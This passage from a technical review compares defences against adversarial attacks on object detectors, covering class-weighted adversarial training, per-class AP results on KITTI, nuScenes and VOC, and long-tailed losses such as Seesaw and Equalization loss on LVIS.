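Since 2021, no published study appears to have trained a detector on attacked images with class weights and reported AP for each class. Researchers who retested CWAT, including Dong and colleagues (on VOC and COCO) and Li and colleagues (on VOC), reported averages. *Object Detectors in the Open Environment* (2024), a survey with its own benchmark, found that CWAT, MTD and two newer defences gave SSD some protection on VOC but only limited robustness on COCO. Class weights have the most to balance on COCO, but any benefit they bring there starts from a low level of robustness.

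Two other defences do not reweight the classes. Zhang, Hou and Yuan (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*, proposed "balanced adversarial focal training" for detectors that locate objects in laser scans. It gives more weight to whichever loss is higher, the one on clean scans or the one on attacked scans. With their settings, losses of 1 and 2 would receive weights of about 30% and 70%. The relative weight of a car and a cyclist in the same scan does not change. *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (2022) builds three candidate perturbations, from the losses for classification, box position and whether an object is present, and trains on the most harmful. This extends MTD's idea to a third loss.

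The closest test of class balancing under attack is in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023). They attacked two versions of DETR3D, a detector that locates objects in three dimensions from a car's cameras. One was trained with class-balanced sampling, which shows scenes with rare categories more often. Neither was trained on attacked images. Averaged over several attacks, the balanced version scored 19.5 out of 100 on the main measure of nuScenes, a driving dataset, and the other scored 17.6. Xie and colleagues conclude that methods for long-tailed data can also improve robustness.

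AP gives that conclusion less support than nuScenes' main measure, which also counts errors in position, size, orientation and speed. Mean AP under attack rose only from 10.8 to 11.3, and it fell slightly, from 8.0 to 7.7, when the attacker changed pixels to cause wrong labels. The balanced version was also a little better on clean images. Without AP for each category, the result can't show whether motorcycles, one of the rare categories, became harder to attack.

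Robustness can become more even without class weights. *Enhancing 3D Robotic Vision Robustness by Minimizing Adversarial Mutual Information* (Darabi, Jayasuriya and colleagues, 2024) is among the few papers to report AP by class for adversarially trained detectors. Darabi and colleagues added a term to the training loss that penalises mutual information, a measure of how much a perturbation reveals about the detector's output, and introduced harder examples gradually. The figures below are for PointPillars, a laser-based detector, on KITTI's road scenes under an attack that shifts the measured points.

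| Training | Car | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Range | Retention: car, pedestrian, cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.7 | 30.6 | 48.8 | 21.1 | 67%, 58%, 78% |
| Adversarial | 59.5 | 37.6 | 52.1 | 21.9 | 75%, 71%, 82% |
| Adversarial, with both additions | 77.0 | 51.4 | 62.9 | 25.6 | 98%, 97%, 99% |

The full method raised the score for pedestrians, the weakest class, by 20.8 points, but cars gained even more, so robustness became less even as measured by range. Retention became almost equal across classes, so by that measure the defence removed nearly all the unevenness that the attack had caused. The remaining gap in scores is close to the one on clean scans, where the same detector scores 26.1 points higher on cars than on pedestrians.

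The attack in these results was probably mild, since even the undefended detector kept more than half its AP on every class, whereas undefended detectors on VOC lose almost all of theirs. KITTI also has only three categories here, so the experiment is weak evidence about a dataset with 80.

Most recent studies omit the figures needed for this kind of check. In *PBCAT*, Li and colleagues give COCO results for people and the average of all categories. Lébé and colleagues built a constrained version of the detector FCOS that raised mean AP on KITTI under A_cls from 35.1 to 69.0, but they don't break the gain down by category.

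### Losses designed for rare categories

The best evidence that class balancing can improve detection of weak classes comes from clean images. LVIS is a dataset with more than 1,200 categories, many of which appear in ten training images or fewer. In ordinary training, every object of a common category also pushes down the detector's scores for rare categories. *Equalization Loss for Long-Tailed Object Recognition* (2020) reduces this pressure. *Seesaw Loss for Long-Tailed Instance Segmentation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) also reduces it, but adds a second factor that restores the penalty when the detector mistakes an object for a rare category.

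*The Equalization Losses* (2022) compares several such methods on LVIS, using a detector that also outlines each object, and reports AP for the outlines.

| Training | Rare categories | Common categories | Frequent categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.0 | 17.2 | 29.5 |
| Oversampling images with rare categories | 14.6 | 23.7 | 29.4 |
| Seesaw loss | 14.8 | 24.0 | 29.8 |
| Equalization loss, best version | 17.7 | 24.3 | 30.2 |

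The best version cut the gap between frequent and rare categories from 29.5 points to 12.5 while slightly improving results on the frequent ones. CWAT had no comparable effect on VOC, but the two problems differ. LVIS counts a category as frequent if it appears in more than 100 training images, and every VOC category does. A loss that helps categories with ten examples may do little for cows or dogs, which have hundreds.

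Adversarial training with these losses might or might not close the gaps on LVIS itself. In long-tailed classifiers, correcting for class size recovered much more clean accuracy than robustness. The result would also depend on which loss the attack maximises. Seesaw loss lowers the penalty for giving a rare category too high a score, so an attack that maximised it would gain less from making people look like rare objects, and the detector would get little training against those errors. Using the ordinary loss for the attack and the balanced loss only to update the network would avoid this. The printed version of CWAT does the reverse.
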